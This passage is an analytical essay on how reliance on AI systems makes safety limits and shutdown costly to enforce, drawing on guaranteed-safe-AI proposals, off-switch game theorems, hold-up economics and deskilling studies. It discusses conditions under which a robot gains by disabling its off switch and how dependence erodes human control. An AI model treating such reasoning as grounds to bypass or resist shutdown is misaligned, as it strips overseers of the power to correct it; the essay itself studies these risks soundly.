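# AI-fostered dependence that makes safety limits costly to enforce

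## Safety guarantees, the people who set them, and influence through circumstances

People are dependent on an AI system when they rely on it and have wholly or partly lost the means to do without it. This matters because most plans for keeping AI systems safe leave somebody with the power to limit them by forbidding an action, narrowing a permission or switching the system off. Limiting a system means losing some of what it does, and that loss becomes harder to make up for as the alternatives decay. The managers of a hospital that has let its night-shift radiologists go can still turn off the software that does their work, but they will be much more reluctant to do so.

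People come to depend on anything useful, such as electricity, and this is not usually considered a fault. Dependence is more troubling when an AI system's own conduct fosters it and the system could have been just as useful while leaving people with better alternatives. This can happen without the system lying or having goals of its own. The people in charge can know all the facts, weigh them sensibly, and conclude that keeping a safety limit would now mean losing too much.

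Such dependence is a problem for any approach to AI safety that relies on people to enforce limits, and it raises a specific difficulty for the approach that aims to prove safety mathematically.

### A guarantee relative to a model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. They argue that ordinary testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. They point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its precautions within a day of release.

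The guarantee needs three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or, failing that, bounds the probability that it doesn't.

Controllers for physical machinery are the easy case, and engineers routinely write specifications that keep them inside a safe region. Take a water tank, ten metres deep, that supplies a small town. Each hour the townspeople draw off somewhere between 0 and 1 metre of water, and a controller either pumps 1 metre in or pumps nothing. Write $x$ for the level now, $u$ for the amount pumped, $d$ for the amount drawn and $x'$ for the level an hour later. The world model is one equation with two ranges:

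$$x' = x + u - d, \qquad u \in \{0, 1\}, \qquad 0 \le d \le 1$$

The safety specification is that the level always stays between 2 and 8 metres. The controller pumps if the level is below 5 metres and otherwise doesn't.

The proof has two cases. If the level is at least 2 but below 5, the controller adds 1 metre and the town takes at most 1, so the level can't fall, and it ends the hour no higher than 6. If the level is between 5 and 8, the controller adds nothing, so the level can't rise, and it falls to 4 at the lowest. Either way, a tank that starts the hour in the safe region ends the hour there, and the same reasoning applies to every later hour. The proof covers every possible pattern of demand, which no amount of testing could do. It doesn't require guessing how likely each pattern is, because the model only lists what the townspeople might do. This treatment is called nondeterminism,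 and Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest it for human behaviour too complex to predict.

But the proof is only about the equation. Suppose a laundry opens and the town can now draw 1.5 metres in an hour. A tank at 2 metres can then drop to 1.5, which is outside the safe region. The proof still has no error, but the model it relies on is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model should include its own uncertainty, and they give a formula for the simplest case. If the model goes wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a specification proved over $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For the tank, a one-in-100,000 chance of model error each hour gives a lower bound of about 92% over a year (8,760 hours). So even with a very good model, the proof leaves a chance of up to about 8% that the specification fails.

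Somebody also has to put an upper limit on $\epsilon$ in the formula, which gets harder when a system changes its own surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and they tell designers to assume this. Under their definition of a guaranteed safe system, the world model must therefore cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification, and err on the side of covering too much where feasible. How much the model must cover depends on what counts as relevant. A specification about water levels makes water levels and whatever moves them relevant, but it doesn't obviously make anything else relevant.

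### The people behind the specification

Someone had to choose the 2 and the 8. Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled through collective deliberation. They see it as an advantage of their approach that outsiders can read a formal specification and a regulator can challenge the assumptions behind it.

The *specifiers* are the people who write, approve, enforce and revise the specification. For the tank, they might be an engineer, a water board and a night-shift operator. They may disagree, and some may stand to lose more from an interruption than others.

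They also can't put everything they care about into the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0, where there is none, to 7, where it completely encodes everything humans might want in every context. The tank's specification would be at about 3, the level for hand-written specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to express. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is far harder to formalise, since whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who takes it. The specifiers of any realistic system will therefore leave things out and have to revise the specification later.

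A *safety limit* is one constraint on the system that the specifiers can keep, tighten, relax or back by suspending the system. Enforcing it can mean quite different things:

- The supplier asks permission to let the tank fall to 1 metre, so that it can pump when electricity is cheap, and the board refuses.
- An inspector finds corrosion high on the tank wall, and the board lowers the upper limit from 8 metres to 5, which leaves the town a smaller reserve.
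- An engineer finds a fault in the controller, and the board suspends it and sends staff to work the valves by hand.

Each of these limits has an *enforcement cost*, which is whatever people lose because the specifiers enforce it. This includes the benefit people give up and any decline in the *fallback*, which is whatever would do the work if the system were suspended or restricted.

Suspension is part of the framework. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring a system while it runs and disabling it if the world model starts to look inaccurate. They also suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it stops or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They concede that shutting down a safety-critical system may be neither possible nor desirable, as with the controller of a self-driving car while the car is in use. For such cases they propose a trustworthy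 backup that can bring things to a safe state.

A backup that only brings a system to a safe stop doesn't replace the service the system provided. A car stopped on the hard shoulder is in a safe state, but its passenger still has to get to work. Similarly, a town still needs water after its water controller has shut down in good order. How long the specifiers are prepared to leave a system off therefore depends on whether there is another way to provide the service.

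### Changing beliefs and changing what options cost

Suppose the water board is deciding whether to suspend the controller over that fault. One way to influence the decision is to truthfully show the board that the fault is harmless. Another is to hide the fault. Persuasion and deception are very different ethically, but both influence the decision through what the board believes.

Now suppose nobody tells the board anything false. The controller has run well for fifteen years. In that time the town has capped its old wells, and the people who knew how to work the valves have retired. The board correctly believes that suspension would mean a month of bottled water, so it leaves the controller on. This is *influence through circumstances*, which changes what people choose by changing the consequences of their options while their beliefs stay accurate. Deception would instead distort the board's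 estimate of those consequences.

Medical ethicists drew a version of this distinction because they needed to know which kinds of pressure invalidate a patient's consent. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish manipulation of options, manipulation of information, and psychological manipulation. They define manipulation as intentional and successful influence that works either by altering a person's actual choices without coercion, or by altering the person's perception of those choices by means other than persuasion.

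Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, build on that definition with an example. Peter invites his friend John to an expensive restaurant. When the bill comes, Peter announces, as he had planned, that he has forgotten his wallet. John pays for both of them because he would never leave a bill unpaid. He may understand everything relevant to that decision, and it may be reasonable. The problem arose earlier, when Peter arranged for John to face that choice. Mandava and Millum call this circumstantial manipulation.

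The water board's position is only loosely like John's. Peter acted on purpose, and Faden and Beauchamp make intention part of their definition, whereas the controller has no plan for the wells. Peter also deceived John to get him to the restaurant, and for Mandava and Millum, influence is manipulative because its means are illegitimate. In their account, asking a colleague for a charitable donation in front of other people, knowing that embarrassment will help, is manipulation if he was lured to the break room with a false promise of cake, but not if he was there anyway.

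A defender of the controller could go further and say that good service is just an offer. Mandava and Millum hold that offers respect a person's autonomy because they add an option and take none away. This is a serious objection to treating all reliance as suspect, and it seems right for a service that people can drop whenever they like. It fits the town less well, because the controller was an extra option alongside the wells in the first year, but the wells were gone by the fifteenth, and on their account an offer doesn't constrain a person's options. Whether the controller is to blame is a separate question, since the town capped the wells itself.

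Philosophers disagree about whether altering someone's options is manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes Joseph Raz's view that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and perverts the way the person reaches decisions, and the view of Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum that manipulation is hidden influence. By either standard, the board that keeps its controller running has not been manipulated, because its reasoning is sound and the capped wells are in plain sight. The case comes closest to accounts that treat manipulation as pressure, exerted by attaching drawbacks to the choice the influencer doesn't want, though those accounts describe an influencer who wants something.

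For safety, the label matters less than the effect. The specifiers decide differently than they would have with the wells open, partly because of the controller's long service. "Influence through circumstances" is the more useful term because it leaves open whether anyone intended the result or did anything wrong. It also covers influence that the usual defences miss, since a test for deception would correctly pass the tank controller.

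### An old worry about machines

The idea is much older than computers. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name "Cellarius". Butler argued, at least partly in jest, that machines were evolving as species do and that humans were breeding their own successors. In his account, the machines take over without conquest. They need people to feed and repair them, people benefit from the arrangement, and more people spend their lives tending machines every year. Butler ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he argues, the objection proves that the servitude has begun and that "we are not only enslaved but are absolutely acquiescent in our bondage."

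Dalrymple and colleagues put Butler first in their list of people who have warned about advanced machines. But he closes by concluding too quickly that if it is impossible for people to give up machines, they are already slaves to them. "Impossible" here really means that giving them up would do too much harm. People can't give up farming or clothes for the same reason, yet they aren't slaves to wheat or wool.

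Butler seems to have seen the difficulty, because his novel *Erewhon* (1872) argues both sides. One fictional author warns that the servant becomes the master by imperceptible steps, and that people would already suffer terribly if they stopped serving their machines. Another replies that machines are only extra limbs that humans keep outside their bodies. The Erewhonians side with the first author and destroy nearly three centuries of inventions, but only after a civil war that is said to have killed half the population.

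The modern form of the worry is whether people could simply unplug an AI system that turned out to be dangerous. Dependence is one obstacle among several. A system might gain power faster than people can react, or its power and harmful goals might escape notice. It might run in so many places that no single switch stops it, or copy itself and spread. It might also have defences, such as weapons, propaganda or legal protection. Some of these obstacles would require a system with considerable ability, and some a hostile one, but dependence can grow around a modest system that everybody likes, much as it grows around a bank that a government can't let fail. Dependence also divides the people who would have to act, because those who stand to lose their livelihood or comforts have a reason to resist shutting the system down.

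The proof about the tank remains valid throughout. The water level stays between 2 and 8 metres for fifteen years, as guaranteed, while the board loses the power to enforce that limit or impose a stricter one. The world model includes the water level but not the wells, and the specification doesn't address how disruptive it would be for the board to switch the controller off. An engineer could try to add both, but it is an open question whether a proof about a more important AI system can cover that system's effect on how hard its own limits are to enforce.

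## How dependence changes the decision to enforce a limit

Suppose a regional power company puts an AI system in charge of its grid. The grid yielded benefits worth 100 when people ran it, and it yields 110 with the AI system (all figures for the grid are in millions of euros a month). The fallback is the old control room and its staff. It is worth 100 at first, but it loses 10 for every year of disuse as people forget procedures, retire or move away.

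Suppose an engineer finds signs of a fault that could cause blackouts. The specifiers, here the company's board and its regulator, put the expected harm at 25 and can avoid it only by suspending the system. If the engineer finds the fault in the first week, suspension loses 110 − 100 = 10 and avoids 25 of harm, so they suspend. If the engineer finds it three years later, when the control room can manage only 70 without the system, suspension loses 110 − 70 = 40, so they leave the system on. They judge the danger to be the same in both cases, and nobody has misled them.

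| Years since deployment | Fallback | Forgone benefit | Fallback loss | Enforcement cost | Suspend to avoid a harm of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 20 | 30 | No |
| 3 | 70 | 10 | 30 | 40 | No |

The enforcement cost has two parts. The *forgone benefit* is how much better off people are with the system than if the company had never deployed it, and it stays at 10. The *fallback loss* is how much worse off the fallback leaves people now than it would have before deployment, and it grows from 0 to 30.

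The split matters because the same enforcement cost can leave people in very different positions. If a better system yielded 140 and the control room stayed at 100, suspending the system would also lose the region 40, all of it forgone benefit, and the specifiers would also leave it on despite the fault. But the region would get 140 − 25 = 115, more than it had before any AI system arrived. With the decayed control room it gets 110 − 25 = 85, so it is worse off than if it had never deployed the system, even though the specifiers have made the best choice open to them.

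Milder limits have the same problem. Suppose the specifiers could avoid a harm of 5 by handing a fifth of the grid back to the staff. If the harm from handing it back scales with the share of the grid, it would be 2 in the first week and 8 after three years, so they would do it early but not late.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI might fail, treats such dependence as weakening effective control, even when an organisation keeps its legal authority and its physical access to the system.

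### The off-switch game

Most theory about switching AI systems off is about the machine's incentives. A system with almost any goal will do worse at it once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proposed a way round this. In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action worth $U$ to the human, where $U$ may be negative, and it has three options:

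- It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

A rational human who knows $U$ allows the action if $U$ is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. Waiting therefore yields $U$ or 0, whichever is larger. The robot doesn't know $U$, so it compares averages:

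$$E[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

The left side is the robot's expected value from waiting, and the right side is its expected value from the better of the other two options. The inequality holds because the larger of $U$ and 0 is never less than either of them. The theorem is therefore that the robot never gains by disabling the switch if the human is rational. If the robot assigns some probability to $U$ being positive and some to it being negative, it does strictly better by leaving the switch alone.

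*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, a robot assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and the booking is worth 30 on average when she does. If she refuses, nothing happens and the value is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

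Later work has mostly looked for cases where the robot won't wait. Neth points out that a robot with a different attitude to risk might not value the information, and that it might mishear the answer. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a robot may not wait even for a perfectly rational human if the robot knows something the human doesn't. In their example, a human wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running, while the assistant knows which version its code was written for. The pair's average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks, but 1.75 if it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which can crash the computer.

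Dependence affects people's decision about whether to shut down an AI system. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) notes that being able to switch a system off protects people only if they can judge when to do so and then act on that judgment. He thinks they may be tempted to keep benefiting from the system instead.

### When being switched off is worth −30

Dependence affects the game by changing the value of switching the AI off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set this value to 0 "without loss of generality", which is correct for a single game because only the difference between the options matters. But fixing it at 0 hides any change in the value from one year to the next. Garber and colleagues allow "off" to have any value, though they keep it at 0 in the file example.

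For the grid, we assign a value of 0 to the world in which the company never deployed the system. With the fault, keeping the system on is worth $U$ = 110 − 25 − 100 = −15. In the first week, switching it off is worth 0, so a rational human switches it off. After three years, switching it off is worth 70 − 100 = −30, which is worse than −15, so the same rational human keeps it on.

The theorem survives this change. If $L$ is the fallback loss, "off" is worth $-L$, and the human allows anything worth at least that much. The robot's comparison becomes:

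$$E[\max(U, -L)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\, -L)$$

The robot still never gains by disabling the switch, for the same reason as before. A designer could prove that the system will always accept shutdown, and the proof would still be correct in year three. But because the human now depends on the system, they would press the switch only if it were worse than −30.

In Rob's case, suppose Alice has let every other way of finding a room lapse, so that turning Rob off is worth −30 to her. She now rejects only bookings worth less than −30 to her, so the chance that she says no falls from 40% to 10%. Booking without asking is still worth 10 to her on average, while asking is worth 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 30 = 10.5. Rob should still ask, but the advantage of asking has shrunk from 8 to 0.5.

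A margin that thin can vanish once the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who sometimes picks the worse option, mostly when little is at stake, and they find that the robot may then do better by not waiting. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive the exact boundary for a robot whose uncertainty about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Waiting is at least as good as the other options exactly when

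$$|\mu| \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

where $\beta$ measures how error-prone the human is. Take $\mu$ = 10, $\sigma$ = 20 and $\beta$ = 10, which means that the human picks an option worse by 10 about 27% of the time. The boundary is then 20, and the robot waits. A fallback loss of 30 raises the value of acting, compared with "off", from 10 to 40, which is past the boundary. The chance that shutdown would be right has dropped from about 31% to 2%, and a mistaken shutdown now costs much more. So with a fallible human, dependence can remove the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone, even though the robot wants only what is best for the human.

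### What a supplier can demand

Suppose an outside firm supplies the system in the grid example, and the 110 is what remains after its fee. In the first week, the supplier could raise the fee by just under 10 and the company would still do better with the system than with its own staff. After three years, the supplier could raise the fee by just under 40.

Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers the cost. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim hard times and push the price down to nearly $3,500, the most any other customer would pay. The owner can also pressure the publisher. A newspaper with no other press available would lose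 a great deal if the owner removed the machine, so a threat to remove it is credible even if doing so would be illegal.

In their theory, people become vulnerable by investing in something that suits only one partner. The power company instead let its alternative lapse, but the gap between its current partner and its next-best option makes it vulnerable in the same way. The supplier could use this to demand something other than money, for example by refusing to renew the contract unless the company lifts a safety limit. If the limit prevents an expected harm of 25, the company would refuse in the first week, when losing the system would do it a harm of 10, and give in after three years, when the harm would be 40.

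Klein and colleagues expect firms to protect themselves by signing long-term contracts, owning the asset, or keeping standby facilities they wouldn't otherwise want. For the grid, only a standby facility lowers the cost of suspending the system. If the company owned the system, no supplier could threaten to remove it, but suspending it would still cost 40.

Dependence can also cause harm when a system stops unexpectedly. Conitzer proposes giving an advanced AI system the goal of being shut down, as a failsafe, while making that goal hard to achieve unless the system becomes dangerously capable. He worries, among other things, that people might come to depend on such a system, perhaps for their survival, before it works out how to shut itself down.

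Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gives a more general account from sociology. He argues that power belongs to a relationship and that one side's power over the other equals the other's dependence on it. A side is more dependent the more it wants what the other provides, and less dependent the more easily it can get that elsewhere, allowing for the drawbacks of the alternatives. Emerson defines power as the amount of resistance one side could overcome. The company's resistance to running a faulty system is worth 25. The supplier could overcome only 10 in the first week, but 40 after three years, which is enough to get the company to run the system.

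Under this definition, the supplier has power even if it never makes a demand, which fits the grid well. The definition fits the AI system itself less well, because Emerson's theory is about people and groups who want things from each other.

Emerson also describes how the weaker side copes. It can restore the balance by wanting the service less or developing alternatives. It can also give the stronger side more reason to value the relationship, or leave it with fewer alternatives, as when several power companies bargain together. Or it can do what Emerson calls cost reduction, changing its own values so that meeting the stronger side's demands hurts less. A board that depends too heavily on its system to suspend it may come to regard a harm of 25 as a normal part of running a grid. The board would still be just as dependent, and might weaken the limit when it next revised the safety specification.

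### Less monitoring and less care

The discussion so far has taken the fault as given, but *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives a reason to expect more faults where customers are dependent. In the paper's model, a supplier decides how much to spend on reducing the risk of harm, and its customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring produces evidence that the customer can use to recover some of its losses and that a regulator can use to punish the supplier.

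The customer's *recourse* is the fraction of the harm it can recover when it has evidence. Burnat and Davidson assume that a switching cost $s$ reduces recourse from $\delta$ to $\delta/(1+s)$, because a customer that can't credibly threaten to leave has little leverage. The customer then gains less from evidence, so it monitors the supplier less. The supplier therefore expects fewer penalties and spends less on safety.

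In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the supplier does nothing. With a switching cost of 1, the supplier's efforts reduce it to 0.27. With a switching cost of 9, the customer does less than a third as much monitoring and the probability of harm is 0.37. For the grid, this would mean that dependence makes the company tolerate worse faults and also makes faults more likely.

The numbers are only illustrative. Even if leaving were impossible, the probability of harm would rise only to about 0.42, because the regulator would still get some evidence from the records the supplier has to provide. Independent audits matter much more in the model. If they are strong enough, the supplier does everything worthwhile to prevent harm, however dependent the customer is. But the model takes the regulator's willingness to punish as given. A regulator whose own region would go dark might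 hesitate to use a penalty that could drive the supplier away.

The model also treats the switching cost as fixed and covers a single period, so it can't show a customer becoming more dependent over time. The grid example adds this growth in dependence.

### When other people bear the risk

A suspension often harms different people from those it protects. Suppose a blackout would spread, so that 20 of the 25 units of expected harm would fall on a neighbouring region and 5 on the company's own customers. Suspending the system in the first week would cause those customers 10 units of harm and spare them 5. A board that answers only to them would leave the system on from the start, although suspending it would be better for the two regions together.

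The neighbours could pay for a suspension. In the first week, it is worth 20 to them and the company's side needs only 5 to break even, so a deal is possible. After three years, the company's side needs 35 and no deal is possible. A regulator responsible for both regions could instead order a suspension, and would be right to do so during the first eighteen months. But opposition to the order grows over time because the customers' net loss from obeying it increases, from 5 in the first week to 15 after one year.

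A split like this also weakens monitoring. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a customer that bears less of the harm monitors less, and the supplier then takes less care.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a hazard analysis method from safety engineering to AI, describes controllers who know they should act but are unwilling to. Some would lose revenue or a service they rely on, and others face powerful investors who want the system to keep running. The paper also describes psychological dependence, in which decision-makers have staked so much money and reputation on a system that they resist admitting it has problems. Unlike influence through circumstances, this kind of dependence distorts what people believe. The two probably occur together in practice, and an outsider may find it hard to tell a board that can't afford to suspend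 its system from one that has convinced itself there is no danger.

### Choosing before deployment and after

One objection is that the specifiers are being sensible. In year three, suspension would cause a loss of 40 to prevent a harm of 25, and a board that blacked out half its region to honour an old limit would deserve to be dismissed.

Given its position in year three, the board is mostly right to keep the faulty system running. The main exception is a board that looks far ahead. If the staff relearned their work as fast as they forgot it, the grid would yield 70 in the first year with the system suspended, then 80, 90 and 100, compared with a steady 85 with the faulty system. The totals would be equal after four years, so it makes sense to keep the system running if the engineers expect to repair the fault sooner than that.

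But the reply doesn't cover the choice the board had before deployment. Let $q$ be the chance that a fault like this is present in the fourth year. If there is no fault, the company gains 10 whatever the state of the control room. If there is a fault, the company suspends the system and gets 0 if the control room is still worth 100, but keeps running and gets −15 if the control room has decayed to 70. A sound control room is therefore worth $15q$ a month in that year. If $q$ is one in five, a board choosing in advance would give up as much as 3 a month in that year to have it, but by year three the board can no longer buy it at that price.

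The same calculation supports part of the reply. With a decayed control room, the system is worth $10 - 25q$ in the fourth year, which is 5 if $q$ is 20%. The board would then deploy it even knowing that it could never justify switching it off. Deployment becomes a mistake for that year only if $q$ is above 40%. So dependence can be worth accepting, but someone has to weigh it beforehand, and a board that looks only at the current month never weighs it.

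Foresight may not be enough either, because the board isn't the only one making plans. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that chooses the best policy at every moment can get worse results than one that binds itself to a rule. One example is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. The government says it won't pay for dams. But people know that once there are houses on the plain, building dams will be the best policy, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, meaning that the best plan in advance includes a later step that nobody will want to carry out when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott stress that this can happen even when the government weighs the whole future correctly at every step.

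Now suppose the power company's board announces on the first day that it will suspend the system over any fault with an expected harm above 10. The control room managers can work out that a suspension would cost 40 in year three, so they don't believe the board will do it. They dismiss the staff who were paid to practise for a suspension, which makes suspension as expensive as they expected. The supplier has made the same calculation and spends less on preventing faults.

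This happens only if someone's earlier decisions depend on what they expect the board to do later. If the control room decayed at the same speed whatever anyone expected, a far-sighted board could account for the decay when deciding whether to deploy.

Kydland and Prescott recommend a rule, and their example suggests that it should act on the earlier choice. People will doubt a promise to suspend the system whatever the cost for the same reason they would doubt a promise never to build dams. A law against building on the flood plain works better because it governs the choice that comes before the dam. For the grid, the equivalent would be a requirement to keep the control room staffed and practised, or a cap on how much enforcement can cost. If the control room is still worth 100 in year three, suspension costs 10, and the board can keep its promise without special resolve.

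## How people lose the ability to do without the system

In the grid example, the control room loses 10 for every year of disuse, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic. Real fallbacks decay in several ways at once, some much faster than others, and training can reverse only some of them.

### Skills, staff, procedures and suppliers

The most familiar kind of decay is fading skill. An operator who no longer balances the grid by hand gets slower at it and makes more mistakes. But the operator still has much of the knowledge, and some practice may bring the skill back.

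It is harder to recover when staff leave and nobody replaces them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a "missing junior loop": beginners learn a profession by doing its routine work, which is also the work that firms find easiest to automate. They write the stock of human experience as $S$ and its rate of change as

$$\dot S = \delta\, T_e^{\gamma}\,(T_m + \sigma T_{sim})^{1-\gamma} - dS$$

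Here $T_e$ is time spent in education, $T_m$ is time spent on routine work, and $T_{sim}$ is time spent on simulated practice, weighted by its realism $\sigma$ (from 0 to 1). The exponent $\gamma$ is the importance of theory relative to practice, $\delta$ sets the speed of learning, and $d$ is the rate at which experience is lost.

The equation multiplies education by practice, so neither can fully replace the other. With $\gamma$ = ½ and no simulation, a firm that automates three quarters of its routine work halves the inflow of new experience and eventually the stock. If it automates all of that work, the inflow stops, however long its trainees study. These results depend on the form of the equation, which is an assumption. Catalini and colleagues cite evidence that demand for entry-level workers has declined in occupations exposed to AI. They also expect AI to make simulated practice much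 better.

Organisations also rebuild their procedures around a system. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) calls this "reverse adaptation", Langdon Winner's term for "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". A power company whose AI system can balance thousands of rooftop solar panels from minute to minute will probably connect more of them and run its lines closer to their limits. After a few years, the former staff could return with their skills intact and still be unable to run the grid because it had changed so much.

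Finally, rival suppliers can disappear. Hila draws on the economist Brian Arthur, who argued that a technology becomes more useful to each adopter as more people adopt it, through experience, economies of scale and the advantages of using what others use. A product with an early lead can therefore stay ahead of a better one. If most power companies choose the same system, its competitors lose the customers and operating experience they need to improve, and some will close. A company that wants to change supplier in year five may then find no other supplier, even if it has kept all its own staff.

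### Measurements in colonoscopy and education

The best evidence that experienced professionals get worse at working without AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, comparing the three months before the centres introduced the software with the three months after. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

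*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling. It notes that this study was a before-and-after comparison without randomisation, so a change in the patients, the season or a longer-term trend could explain the result. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at every centre, but by very different amounts.

The drop was also surprisingly fast if the cause was forgetting. According to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, each of these doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and after the software arrived they used it on a random selection of patients, so they still regularly worked unaided. People with that much experience probably don't forget how to spot an adenoma within three months while they keep practising. It seems more likely that they got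 used to being prompted and paid less attention without the prompts, which might be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Researchers in a Norwegian trial looked for the same effect and didn't find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

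| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after removal than before. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That rules out a fall as large as the Polish study's central estimate of 0.69, although the two studies counted different things. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their improvement, but this retained gain disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer in the last phase, the same three who had found polyps least often at the start.

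The Norwegian result offers limited reassurance because the software hadn't helped the experienced doctors, and people who gain nothing from a tool have little reason to rely on it. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that the Polish finding applies generally, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another colonoscopy study, interprets that study as a sign that doctors learn from the software. None of this research tests the situation in the grid example, where nobody does the work by hand for years.

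An experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI stops people from learning a skill in the first place. According to a summary in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 during four 90-minute sessions later scored 17% lower than a control group on an exam taken without it. Another group used a version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and had no such loss.

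These students had no established skill to lose, so the result is more relevant to what happens when staff are replaced than to how existing skills fade. Trainees who learn to run a grid alongside an AI system may qualify without ever being able to run it alone. The result for the hint-giving version suggests that how much ability people end up with depends on how a system helps them, not only on whether they use one.

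### Developers who don't want to work without AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, came across reliance on AI while trying to measure something else (METR, 2026). In early 2025, it found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI tools. That August, it began a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

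This time, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and another compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR estimated a speed-up of 18% for developers who had been in the first study and 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. It considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing.

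METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers, and it thinks the missing developers and tasks are a minority. More importantly, someone who refuses to work without AI may still be able to do so. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If such a task would also have taken 20 hours before AI tools existed, the 18 extra hours are all forgone benefit, not fallback loss. METR didn't test whether the developers had become slower at working without AI.

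The finding shows that people can resist a limit on AI even when they are paid to accept it for a few tasks. A board that suspended its grid system might face the same resistance from its engineers, whether or not their skills had faded. Some developers also told METR that they now took on different kinds of tasks that suited AI, which is a small case of reverse adaptation.

### How reliability reduces independence

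No study cited here tracks what happens to a fallback that goes unused for years, so claims about the long run rest on mathematical models. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask how much independence from AI humans would keep under natural selection.

In their model, each person either maintains the ability to live without AI or relies on it. Independence costs a fraction $c$ of a person's offspring. In each human generation there is a probability $p$ that the AI fails, and then only independent people have any offspring. If members of a lineage choose independence with probability $f$, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

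$$p \log\,[f(1-c)] + (1-p)\log(1-cf)$$

The first term is growth in generations when the AI fails, and it rises with $f$. The second is growth in normal generations, and it falls with $f$. The total is greatest where the two effects balance:

$$\frac{p}{f} = \frac{(1-p)\,c}{1-cf} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f^* = \min(1,\; p/c)$$

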